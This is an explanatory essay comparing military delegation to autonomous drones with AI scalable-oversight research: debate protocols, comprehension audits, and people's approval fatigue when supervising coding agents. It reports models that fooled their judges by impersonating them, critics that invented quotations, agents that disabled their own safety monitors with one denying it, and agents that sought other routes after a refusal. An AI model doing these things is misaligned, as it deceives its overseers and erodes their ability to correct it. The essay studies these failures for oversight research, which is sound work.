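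The machine's lack of trust in its commander may not matter much. Human subordinates need that trust partly because they fear punishment for honest mistakes, and software has no such fear. The commander's trust in the machine is harder to replace. She can rely on a good officer in untested situations, but she needs a test record to rely on a drone. If the drone makes no mistakes in 3,000 representative trials, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. That estimate holds only for conditions like those in the trials, but mission command exists largely to deal with unexpected conditions.

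A software update can also make the record out of date. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, therefore recommends a rule on when to repeat the legal review of decision-support software after its model changes.

Shared understanding is more promising. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence* argues that the whole system would break down if an AI could not interpret a commander's intent. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) think a soldier could give a drone swarm an objective, a purpose and limits if the algorithm shared the soldier's points of reference. They want the Army to collect those points of reference as data, much as officers build a shared stock of examples from wargames and map exercises.

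Current AI models can restate an order fluently, but this is weak evidence that they understand it. Grant learned more about how Sherman understood his letter from Sherman's plan than he would have from a copy of the letter. A commander could similarly test the drones' software on several hundred invented cases, including some with captured guns, and compare its choices with her own. Agreement would prove little about other cases, but she would find any disagreements in the test before using the drones.

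A machine cannot be held accountable for what it does as a human subordinate can. Officers know they may be disciplined, and this affects how they behave. Soldiers must also refuse clearly unlawful orders, while machines, as Bunker put it, do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice." Engineers can build in some refusals as fixed constraints, and records can replace some of a subordinate's testimony, but punishment has to fall on people, mainly the commander and those who designed or approved the machine.

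Holding a commander responsible for limits she set in advance is fair only if she knew enough when she set them. Devitt argues that a commander who is given partial information to suit someone else's agenda has not decided freely and so is not morally responsible. Practice may be far from Devitt's ideal. The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorize a strike recommended by an ally's AI and cannot fully audit the model. Published Australian doctrine does not yet settle what standard that commander has to meet. An advance directive would help only if the ally disclosed the model's weaknesses before the operation.

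### Is "command" a new name for lost control?

When a drone attacks within limits set in advance, nobody has decided to strike a particular howitzer at that moment, and if the link is down, nobody can stop the strike. A critic could say that calling this command lends it the prestige of a military tradition without giving anyone more influence. American doctrine partly supports this criticism. The U.S. Army holds that effective command is impossible without control, so command can't simply replace control, and it expects commanders to check on their subordinates during an operation.

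Defenders of human control can answer that the commander of the drones has more influence than an officer who approves strikes every few seconds, because she chose what, where and when the drones may attack and had time to think about it. The U.S. Army counts orders and commander's intent among the means of control. Britain's policy and the tracking condition also allow for control through limits set beforehand. The idea of control that Hepworth and colleagues reject is therefore stricter than the one many supporters hold, and much of the disagreement is about what "control" means.

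Commanders may also be less willing to delegate than the theory assumes. Officers told Neads and colleagues that digital links had encouraged their superiors to intervene in small tactical decisions. One said that mission command and micromanagement "tend to go hand-in-hand." A commander who can watch the drones' video may keep interfering until the enemy jams the link, and then have to depend on limits she never took seriously.

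The defense succeeds where the commander can work out the worst that her order allows. If the limits hold, the worst the twelve drones can do is make four strikes inside a known box within 40 minutes, on anything the software might mistake for a howitzer or on howitzers that friendly troops have captured. She can decide whether stopping the shelling is worth that risk. She could not judge the risk if she ordered the software only to "stop the shelling" and left it to work out the limits, or if the machine may relax its limits when it loses contact. An army could require her to write down the worst permitted outcome and sign it before launch.

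## Scalable oversight: how civilian AI research proposes to supervise stronger systems

The commander of the twelve drones could work out the worst outcome her order allowed because she understood howitzers, drones and the valley. Civilian AI researchers are preparing for cases where supervisors lack such understanding. If an AI system writes a long proof or a million lines of code, the person responsible may be unable to tell good work from bad, however long she studies it.

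Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, though the term first described an easier one. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered AI systems that people can evaluate properly only occasionally because their budget for oversight is limited. In training, such a system has to learn mostly from signals that are easier to obtain but less reliable. The paper suggested experiments in which a system sees its true reward in only a small fraction of cases and must learn which of the other signals predict it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) addressed the case in which the AI system may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

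The officer with 60 recommendations an hour lacked only time, and she caught an average of 0.6 of the 6 errors. If she had the ten hours she needs to check all 60 but could detect only one error in ten because she didn't understand the evidence, she would still catch an average of 0.6. More hours wouldn't help her, and colleagues with the same training would probably miss the same errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) explains that some researchers call this second problem "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also refer to a large number of outputs.

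Mistakes in supervision do lasting damage when they occur during training. Developers train language models partly on ratings of their answers, so a rater who mistakes a persuasive wrong answer for a correct one teaches the model to persuade. When a model learns to exploit errors in its ratings, researchers call this reward hacking.

### Critiques, smaller parts and imperfect labels

The simplest proposal is to have an AI model criticize the work before a person judges it. A supervisor who can't tell whether a 2,000-line program is correct may still confirm that line 214 fails when a list is empty. But she depends on the critic to find the flaw, and she needs to notice when a reported flaw isn't real.

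Another approach is to break the task into parts that a supervisor can check. A pharmacist who can't read code could test a dosing program in pieces, by checking that one part records the patient's weight correctly and another looks up the right dose per kilogram. But checking the parts separately can miss errors in how they work together. Both parts could pass her tests, and the program could still give a dangerous dose if the first part reports pounds and the second expects kilograms.

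In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model trains on labels from a weaker supervisor, including the wrong ones. Researchers hope the strong model can already partly do the task and needs the labels mainly to learn which task people want. Suppose the supervisor labels 80 percent of examples correctly, and the strong model would reach 95 percent accuracy if it trained on perfect labels. If it reaches 89 percent with the supervisor's labels, it has recovered 9 of the 15 points, or 60 percent of the gap. The method works best when the supervisor's mistakes are random. If the supervisor always marks confident answers as correct, the model can learn to sound confident.

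### A debate over 1,024 invoices

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides which answer is right. The researchers expected debate to favor the truth because it should be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Suppose model A states that 1,024 invoices add up to $700,000, when the true total is $690,000, and model B disputes this. The rules require A to give one subtotal for the first 512 invoices and another for the rest. If the two subtotals add up to $700,000, at least one must be wrong, and B picks a wrong one. A then has to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds the dispute is about one invoice, which A says is for $15,000 and B says is for $5,000. The judge only has to do ten small additions and read that invoice to find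 that B is right.

Doubling the number of invoices would add only one round, and a calculation with a million steps would need about 20 rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) formally analyzes how much of a debate the judge must inspect and concludes that very little can be enough, even for complex tasks.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic case. One model writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute to which version of a software library the company is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

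Debate can fail at the last step if the models disagree about whether the final invoice is a forgery and the judge can't recognize one, so she has to guess. It can also fail earlier, when B can detect that A is wrong but can't find the mistake. Suppose A claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such a number. A divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains one. If the number is the product of two large primes, at most two of these claims are false, and B can only guess which. B will challenge a true claim at least 998 times in 1,000, and A will appear to be right.

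Here the judge could run the quick test herself, but many real questions have no such test. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it emerged naturally in earlier debate experiments.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

As a remedy, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which B no longer has to find the flaw. A, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and B, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. A then chooses a claim and says whether B's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. A earns a reward only if it is right about the direction, and the reward is proportional to B's error. Human judgment settles the final round.

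Suppose model A makes ten claims and exactly one is false, but neither A nor model B can tell which. B gives each claim a 10 percent chance of being false. A will probably pick a true claim, where B's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If A again hides the flaw among ten smaller claims, B's estimate will be off by about 1 point. A therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

The method's main drawback is that it rejects correct arguments whose conclusions would not survive small errors in the supporting claims. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A chain of ten deductions is more fragile because any mistake breaks it. In the proof, an argument has stability *ρ* if a chance *ε* of error in each claim changes the conclusion with a probability of at most *ρε*. The drug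 argument has a *ρ* of 4 and the chain a *ρ* of 10. The proof guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> in a debate with *d* levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the chain, which could be hard to detect in noisy training.

The method may also require a lot of computation. The proof's upper limit on B's computing effort includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* claims at a time, which is about a billion when *q* is ten. The guarantee in its present form dates only from July 2026, when a new version corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

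### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Researchers can't yet test these methods on an AI system that is better than every person at everything, and they would have no way to grade the results if they could. Bowman and colleagues used a substitute called sandwiching. They chose questions on which the model was more capable than laypeople but less capable than experts, so they could use experts' answers to check whether the laypeople had supervised it well. Participants who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on exam questions and timed reading tests than they or the model did alone.

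*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the research that followed. Model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the models sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, though their own work was also harder to criticize.

Debate had mixed results. Short debates about reading passages did not help judges in 2022. Later experiments found gains when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 experiment led by Zachary Kenton found much weaker effects when the judge had the same material as the debaters. Some of the earlier gains probably came from the debaters giving the judge evidence, which is useful but doesn't show that a judge can evaluate reasoning beyond her own ability. The models in these experiments were also much weaker than today's.

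### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how much stronger than its supervisor a system can be before the supervisor loses control of it. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They measured the models' skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts a rating gap into a chance of winning. A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10<sup>400/400</sup>), or about 9 percent.

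They rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent in each game, and estimated how both ratings rose with the model's general ability. They then used these estimates to calculate the chance that oversight would succeed when the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
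| Debate | Choose the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 percent indicates almost no oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. This rate cannot be compared directly with the much lower rates in the other games, where a player who acted at random would almost never win.

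The estimates already assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 51 percent. The success rates generally fell further as the gap between the models grew.

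In one result that favors debate, more capable judges did better on a test of truthfulness, while more capable debaters were no better at winning over the judge. If this pattern held for much stronger models, improving the judge would help oversight more than improving the debaters would harm it. But the models were playing roles assigned by their prompts, and a real attempt to deceive an overseer could go differently. The ratings of general ability came from a website where people vote on models' answers, so they reflect popularity as well as skill. The percentages are best read as indicating a direction rather than as forecasts.

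### People as judges

Experiments since 2025 have tested whether real people supervise better with these methods. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percent overall, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3 percent.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), the largest recent test, reports five experiments with 507 people in all. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. In the main experiment, each person picked one of two statements, read a debate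 between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant improvement. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. So debate appears to help people correct a mistaken belief, and one-sided advice does not.

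It's less clear that debate made them good judges. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with so few people, 57.6 percent could still be luck. The debate group also started 10 points below the group with a single adviser, so it had more room to improve. The groups' final scores differed by about 9 points, which is too small a gap to establish with samples of this size.

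When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves added no measurable improvement. After a debate, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time. An organization could accept those judgments and send the rest to someone better qualified, but the high-confidence judgments were only 28 percent of the total, and a quarter of them were still wrong.

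*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of other forms of assistance, in which people consulted an AI model on subjects where they were unlikely to know anything it didn't. Unlike the participants in 2022, they gained no overall advantage from it. The model was highly accurate, which left people little to add, and experts judged much of the AI-written research guidance in the second study to be unhelpful.

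*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows how assistance can reduce the value of a human check. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Three people rated each item, and the most common answer counted. Without help, people were right on 62.5 percent of the items and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3 percent. On 12.7 percent of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78 percent.

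The researchers then gave people AI help, which in one version meant showing them Sonnet's three best answers with reasons, in random order. On the items that Sonnet had got wrong by itself, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent, so they could correct about 280 of its errors instead of about 500. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better where Sonnet was right.

Another version tested decomposition, in which a Gemini model split each task into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the others to people. Overall accuracy rose by 2 points, but accuracy on items Gemini got wrong by itself fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. On one set of questions, the model had filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The drop looks like automation bias, though the comparison between conditions was observational and other differences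 may have contributed.

To judge whether assistance works, a supervisor should therefore look at the cases the AI gets wrong, because average performance across all cases can rise even as people get worse at catching the AI's errors. Debate may partly avoid this problem because it always includes an argument against the wrong answer. In the first version of assistance, by contrast, people saw several suggestions from one model and rarely chose a correct one that the model had ranked lower.

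### Models as judges

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to do much of the judging. In the October 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, this did not work reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be due to chance. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had much less room to improve than the human judges did.

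Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in pairs where the critic model was better than the judge model at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said, which may explain some of the mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer, a critic using the same model said whether it agreed, and the weaker model judged the answer. Debate helped in three pairs, mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and judges tended to summarize its objections without checking them.

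A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This favors stopping after one critique, at least when judging finished answers to problems like these, but five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

Debate may be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller, weaker model judging its answers. They withheld the correct answers from training so that they could use them to measure cheating. When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to fool it. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of solutions included text that impersonated the judge. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

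The researchers then added a critic, the same model in a second role, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. This version kept its accuracy for much longer. At its best it solved 74.7 percent of new problems, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain was only about 2 points, or 45 percent of the gap between the other two. The stability matters more, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training before accuracy fell.

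The critic learned to cheat too. In early tests it won almost every time by writing long arguments, which the judge favored, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. A word limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will produce models that fool the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. It is uncertain whether the method would work in subjects with no agreed right answer, where developers need it most.

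*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest between models with a joint search for the exact point on which they disagree. The models may change their answers along the way, and a weaker model judges the result. Judges were right 62.1 percent of the time on expert-level questions, compared with 49.2 percent after a standard debate. But the method assumes that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. If both agree on a wrong answer, the judge will almost always accept it. The method could help supervise honest systems that make mistakes, but it offers no protection from models that try to mislead their supervisor.

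### What the laboratories use

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there is "no documented case" of leading AI laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. Whether this is right depends on what counts as scalable oversight. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) includes in scalable oversight training on AI feedback, in which a model evaluates answers according to principles that people have written. Anthropic has trained its models this way, so the statement is wrong under that broad definition.

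Laboratories also have models review one another's work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who said the company had "really no choice" but to have one copy of its Astra model read another's output. This resembles critique, but the description includes no requirement that a person check the critic, a step that research on critique was supposed to make possible.

AI laboratories don't seem to use debate or nested oversight to train their products. Google DeepMind's debate training was an experiment on mathematics problems, and its researchers leave less clear-cut tasks to future work. However, laboratories publish little about how they train their products, so the lack of documents is only moderate evidence that they don't use these methods.

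### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues are more worried about the amount of AI work than its difficulty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. That definition doesn't require the person to understand the result. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

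The proposed remedy is to test whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors inside a laboratory would pick a piece of work, such as a change to how the laboratory trains a model, and study it without telling the team. They would then call in the people responsible, with too little notice for anyone to learn what they had not already understood. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team would explain how the work was designed, what it does and how it can fail. The team could use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers.

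For every important aspect of the work, at least one person would have to show adequate understanding. The standard is higher for the design, the code and the research process than for the results. Nobody would have to explain a model's internal behavior if no one in the field can. The auditors would also judge whether the team understood the work when approving it, since understanding gained afterwards could not have prevented a mistake.

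A team could pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team had fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in force during the appeal. Individuals would not face discipline for a failed audit, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

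The auditors would need only a sample. If a share *f* of a laboratory's projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 99 percent chance of finding one would take 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if only 5 percent would. A fairly small number of audits could therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but they would easily miss a single dangerous project unless the auditors had other reasons to look at it.

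Nobody has yet reported a trial of these audits at a leading laboratory. Their great advantage over the other proposals is that they could expose a meaningless approval even if the work itself is sound. But they can't make difficult work understandable. If an AI system produced research that no person could follow, an honest audit would fail every time and the work would have to stop. A laboratory that feared falling behind its rivals would then have a strong reason to lower the standard.

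## What military oversight and AI alignment can learn from each other

A programmer who supervises a coding agent does a job similar to that of an officer who approves strikes proposed by software. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and also runs commands, edits files and fetches web pages. Before a risky step, the agent shows the command and waits for the programmer to approve or refuse it. The two roles are similar partly because they share a history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea that a human in the loop should authorize consequential actions to the debate about autonomous weapons. But software companies log these approvals and sometimes publish the totals, so outsiders know much more about how programmers behave than about how targeting officers do.

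### How often people approve an agent's actions

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. However, users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

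A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9 percent of all commands. The share of dangerous commands that people catch is a more useful measure, so Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker, a second AI model that reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

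The people also added almost nothing to the checker. They refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone.

Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making the checker the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the decline over time. Even so, 13.6 percent is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

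Software engineers call this approval fatigue, and Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found evidence of it in ordinary work. Their study, *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments per review fell by 22 percent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of the code's quality.

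People who carefully check one part of a system's work can still be careless about another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

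The way agents request approval is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

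Better displays may not be enough to make human oversight more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A clearer military targeting display could likewise speed up approvals without reducing mistakes.

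### Routine instructions that agents took as permission

Monitoring can fail as well as approval. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had weakened its safety monitoring during routine programming work. One agent had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat, and it took this as a reason to turn off automatic security alerts. The other was moving a program to a new setup and removed the program's monitor to match an existing example, then denied this to the user. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

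Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. The people who instructed them had said what they wanted done, but not that the monitoring should stay on, probably because it seemed too obvious to mention. The commander of the twelve drones had the same problem, because she had not told the drones to spare the captured howitzers.

The false denial is more worrying than the removal, because a user who relied on the agent's report would have had no reason to look further. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The overseer needs a record of the agent's actions that the agent does not write and cannot edit, whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

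### Comparing the two fields

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend, and scalable oversight is one part of it. The table compares typical military practice with AI alignment.

| | Military oversight | AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What people oversee | Mostly a single strike or a mission plan | Single actions, plans, finished work and the model's trained disposition |
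| When | In testing, before launch, sometimes until impact, and in later inquiries | In training, before release, during a task and afterwards |
| Who oversees | Testers, lawyers, operators and commanders, mostly within one chain of command | Developers, users, auditors and other AI models, often in different organizations |
| What the overseer can know | Usually whether the target is right, given time and good evidence | Sometimes not whether the work is right, even with unlimited time |
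| How the system might mislead | Through error or enemy deception | Also by persuading, concealing or deliberately underperforming |
| Who answers for failure | The commander and the state | Less settled: the user, the company using the system or its developer |

A trained disposition is a general tendency in a model's behavior that developers shape during training. Weapons testers also examine general behavior, but a radar-hunting munition is built for one task, while a language model may take on thousands that nobody tested. The news site Transformer reported that OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra's alignment as its main protection against misaligned behavior and monitoring of the model's reasoning as an additional layer. This is similar to an army relying mainly on an officer's character and only secondarily on inspections.

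The timing of oversight matters more for weapons than for software. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action. Late detection is tolerable if a backup can restore a deleted file, but it is useless for a missile strike. Some software actions, such as publishing a secret, are just as irreversible.

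Oversight also works at several levels. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who correct single outputs in real time, people who watch for patterns and redesign the system, and people who enforce rules and contracts. Military promises that "a human decides" mostly concern real-time correction. But to notice an outdated target database or a confidence threshold set too low, someone has to review many cases together, because each approval may seem reasonable by itself.

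*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, a group can have control at one level and lose it at another. For example, a government might decide when a war starts and ends while nobody reliably prevents strikes on the wrong buildings. An outdated list of coordinates could cause this kind of loss, even without a superintelligent machine.

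### Test and train the people who approve

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on overseeing AI as either conceptual or limited to artificial checking tasks, so even the best-supported lessons may not apply to real work.

Planting errors and counting how many overseers catch has the strongest support, at least as a way to test whether oversight works. Anthropic's experiment revealed a weakness that approval rates alone could not. In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the visible checks. They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking overseers how sure they are is a poor substitute for testing them.

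Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. They also acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of overseeing well. The measure is also imprecise when few errors are planted. An officer who catches 18 of 20 has a measured rate of 90 percent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. Planting more errors would give a better estimate, but it would also make errors more common than normal, which would keep her unusually alert.

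Armed forces have a further reason to be careful with planted targets, because one that operators fail to catch could lead to a real strike. Patriot commanders in 2003 thought their standby procedure would prevent accidental firing, but it didn't. It is safer to test with planted targets in exercises or on a copy of the live system that isn't connected to weapons.

Planted errors may be better for measuring reviewers' alertness than for maintaining it. Dissanayake and colleagues also included code with a fault that the checks exposed. Participants who were given code with a hidden fault immediately afterwards found it in 12 of 24 cases, but only in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, but they give reason to doubt that one embarrassing mistake will keep a reviewer careful for a week.

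Some evidence also supports training overseers in the subject and not just the tool. Beginners in the programming language found and fixed 17 percent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. However, the beginner group had only six people and the advanced group seven, and skill levels were not randomly assigned. The West Point cadets also followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but those groups were not randomly assigned either.

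Telling people about the danger may not help much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Feedback on a person's own results looks more promising. In the laboratory study, the share of hidden faults that participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent after they saw how their first three solutions had performed, though practice could also explain this.

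### Match review to the cost of a mistake and budget time for it

The U.S. Air Force's guidance requires more human judgment where errors would do more harm. Claude Code's automatic mode follows a similar principle. The agent may read files and edit those in its project without any check, while commands that could do real damage go to an automated checker. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

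The main argument for a filter that sends people only the most dangerous requests is that their attention is scarce, and the filter gives them more time for each request.

However, the filter has to recognize which actions are dangerous, and a harmful step can look routine, such as removing a monitor while copying a program. When Anthropic tested its checker on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the checker let 17 percent through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but treated a vague instruction as consent. A request to clean up some work, for instance, does not obviously authorize overwriting the project's history. Fixed rules would help. An organization could send every attempt to disable monitoring to a person, whatever the earlier instructions were.

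The evidence supports part of this lesson. The checker did much better than the testers at stopping obviously dangerous commands, but that study didn't test whether people are more careful when they receive fewer requests. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans suggests that people can be attentive when a decision seems important. But users may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have found a danger.

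One reason to budget time for oversight is that nobody can finish a ten-minute check in 86 seconds. The experimental evidence that more time improves oversight is weaker. Participants in the laboratory study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the difference may be time spent repairing the fault after finding it.

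Elapsed time is also a poor measure of attention. Among the open-source reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed, the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while the reviewers wrote fewer comments. The code was probably waiting in a queue. An army that reported only how long each proposal stayed with an officer could mistake waiting time for attention. It would need to know how long she spent examining evidence and what she opened.

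### Set limits first and put someone in charge

Armies have more experience than software companies in setting limits before delegating a task. Programmers seem to want something similar for AI agents. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. An instruction in an agent's prompt therefore gives weaker protection than a barrier outside the agent, such as an account without permission to delete anything. Similarly, ordering a drone not to leave a valley depends on the software that interprets the order, so it is more reliable to give the drone only enough fuel for the valley.

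Barriers have drawbacks. Anthropic describes isolating an agent as safe but hard to maintain, because each new ability needs its own settings. An agent can also respect every barrier and still do more than anyone asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route after a person refuses permission. Looking for another route is useful if the person only objected to the use of one password, but harmful if they objected to the whole idea. The case for setting limits first rests on reported failures, engineering judgment and analogy with military command, not on trials comparing delegation with and without such limits.

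The case for naming one responsible person has more direct support, although it comes mainly from teams of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a manager agent and eight programmer agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance them. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's gap was only 3 points.

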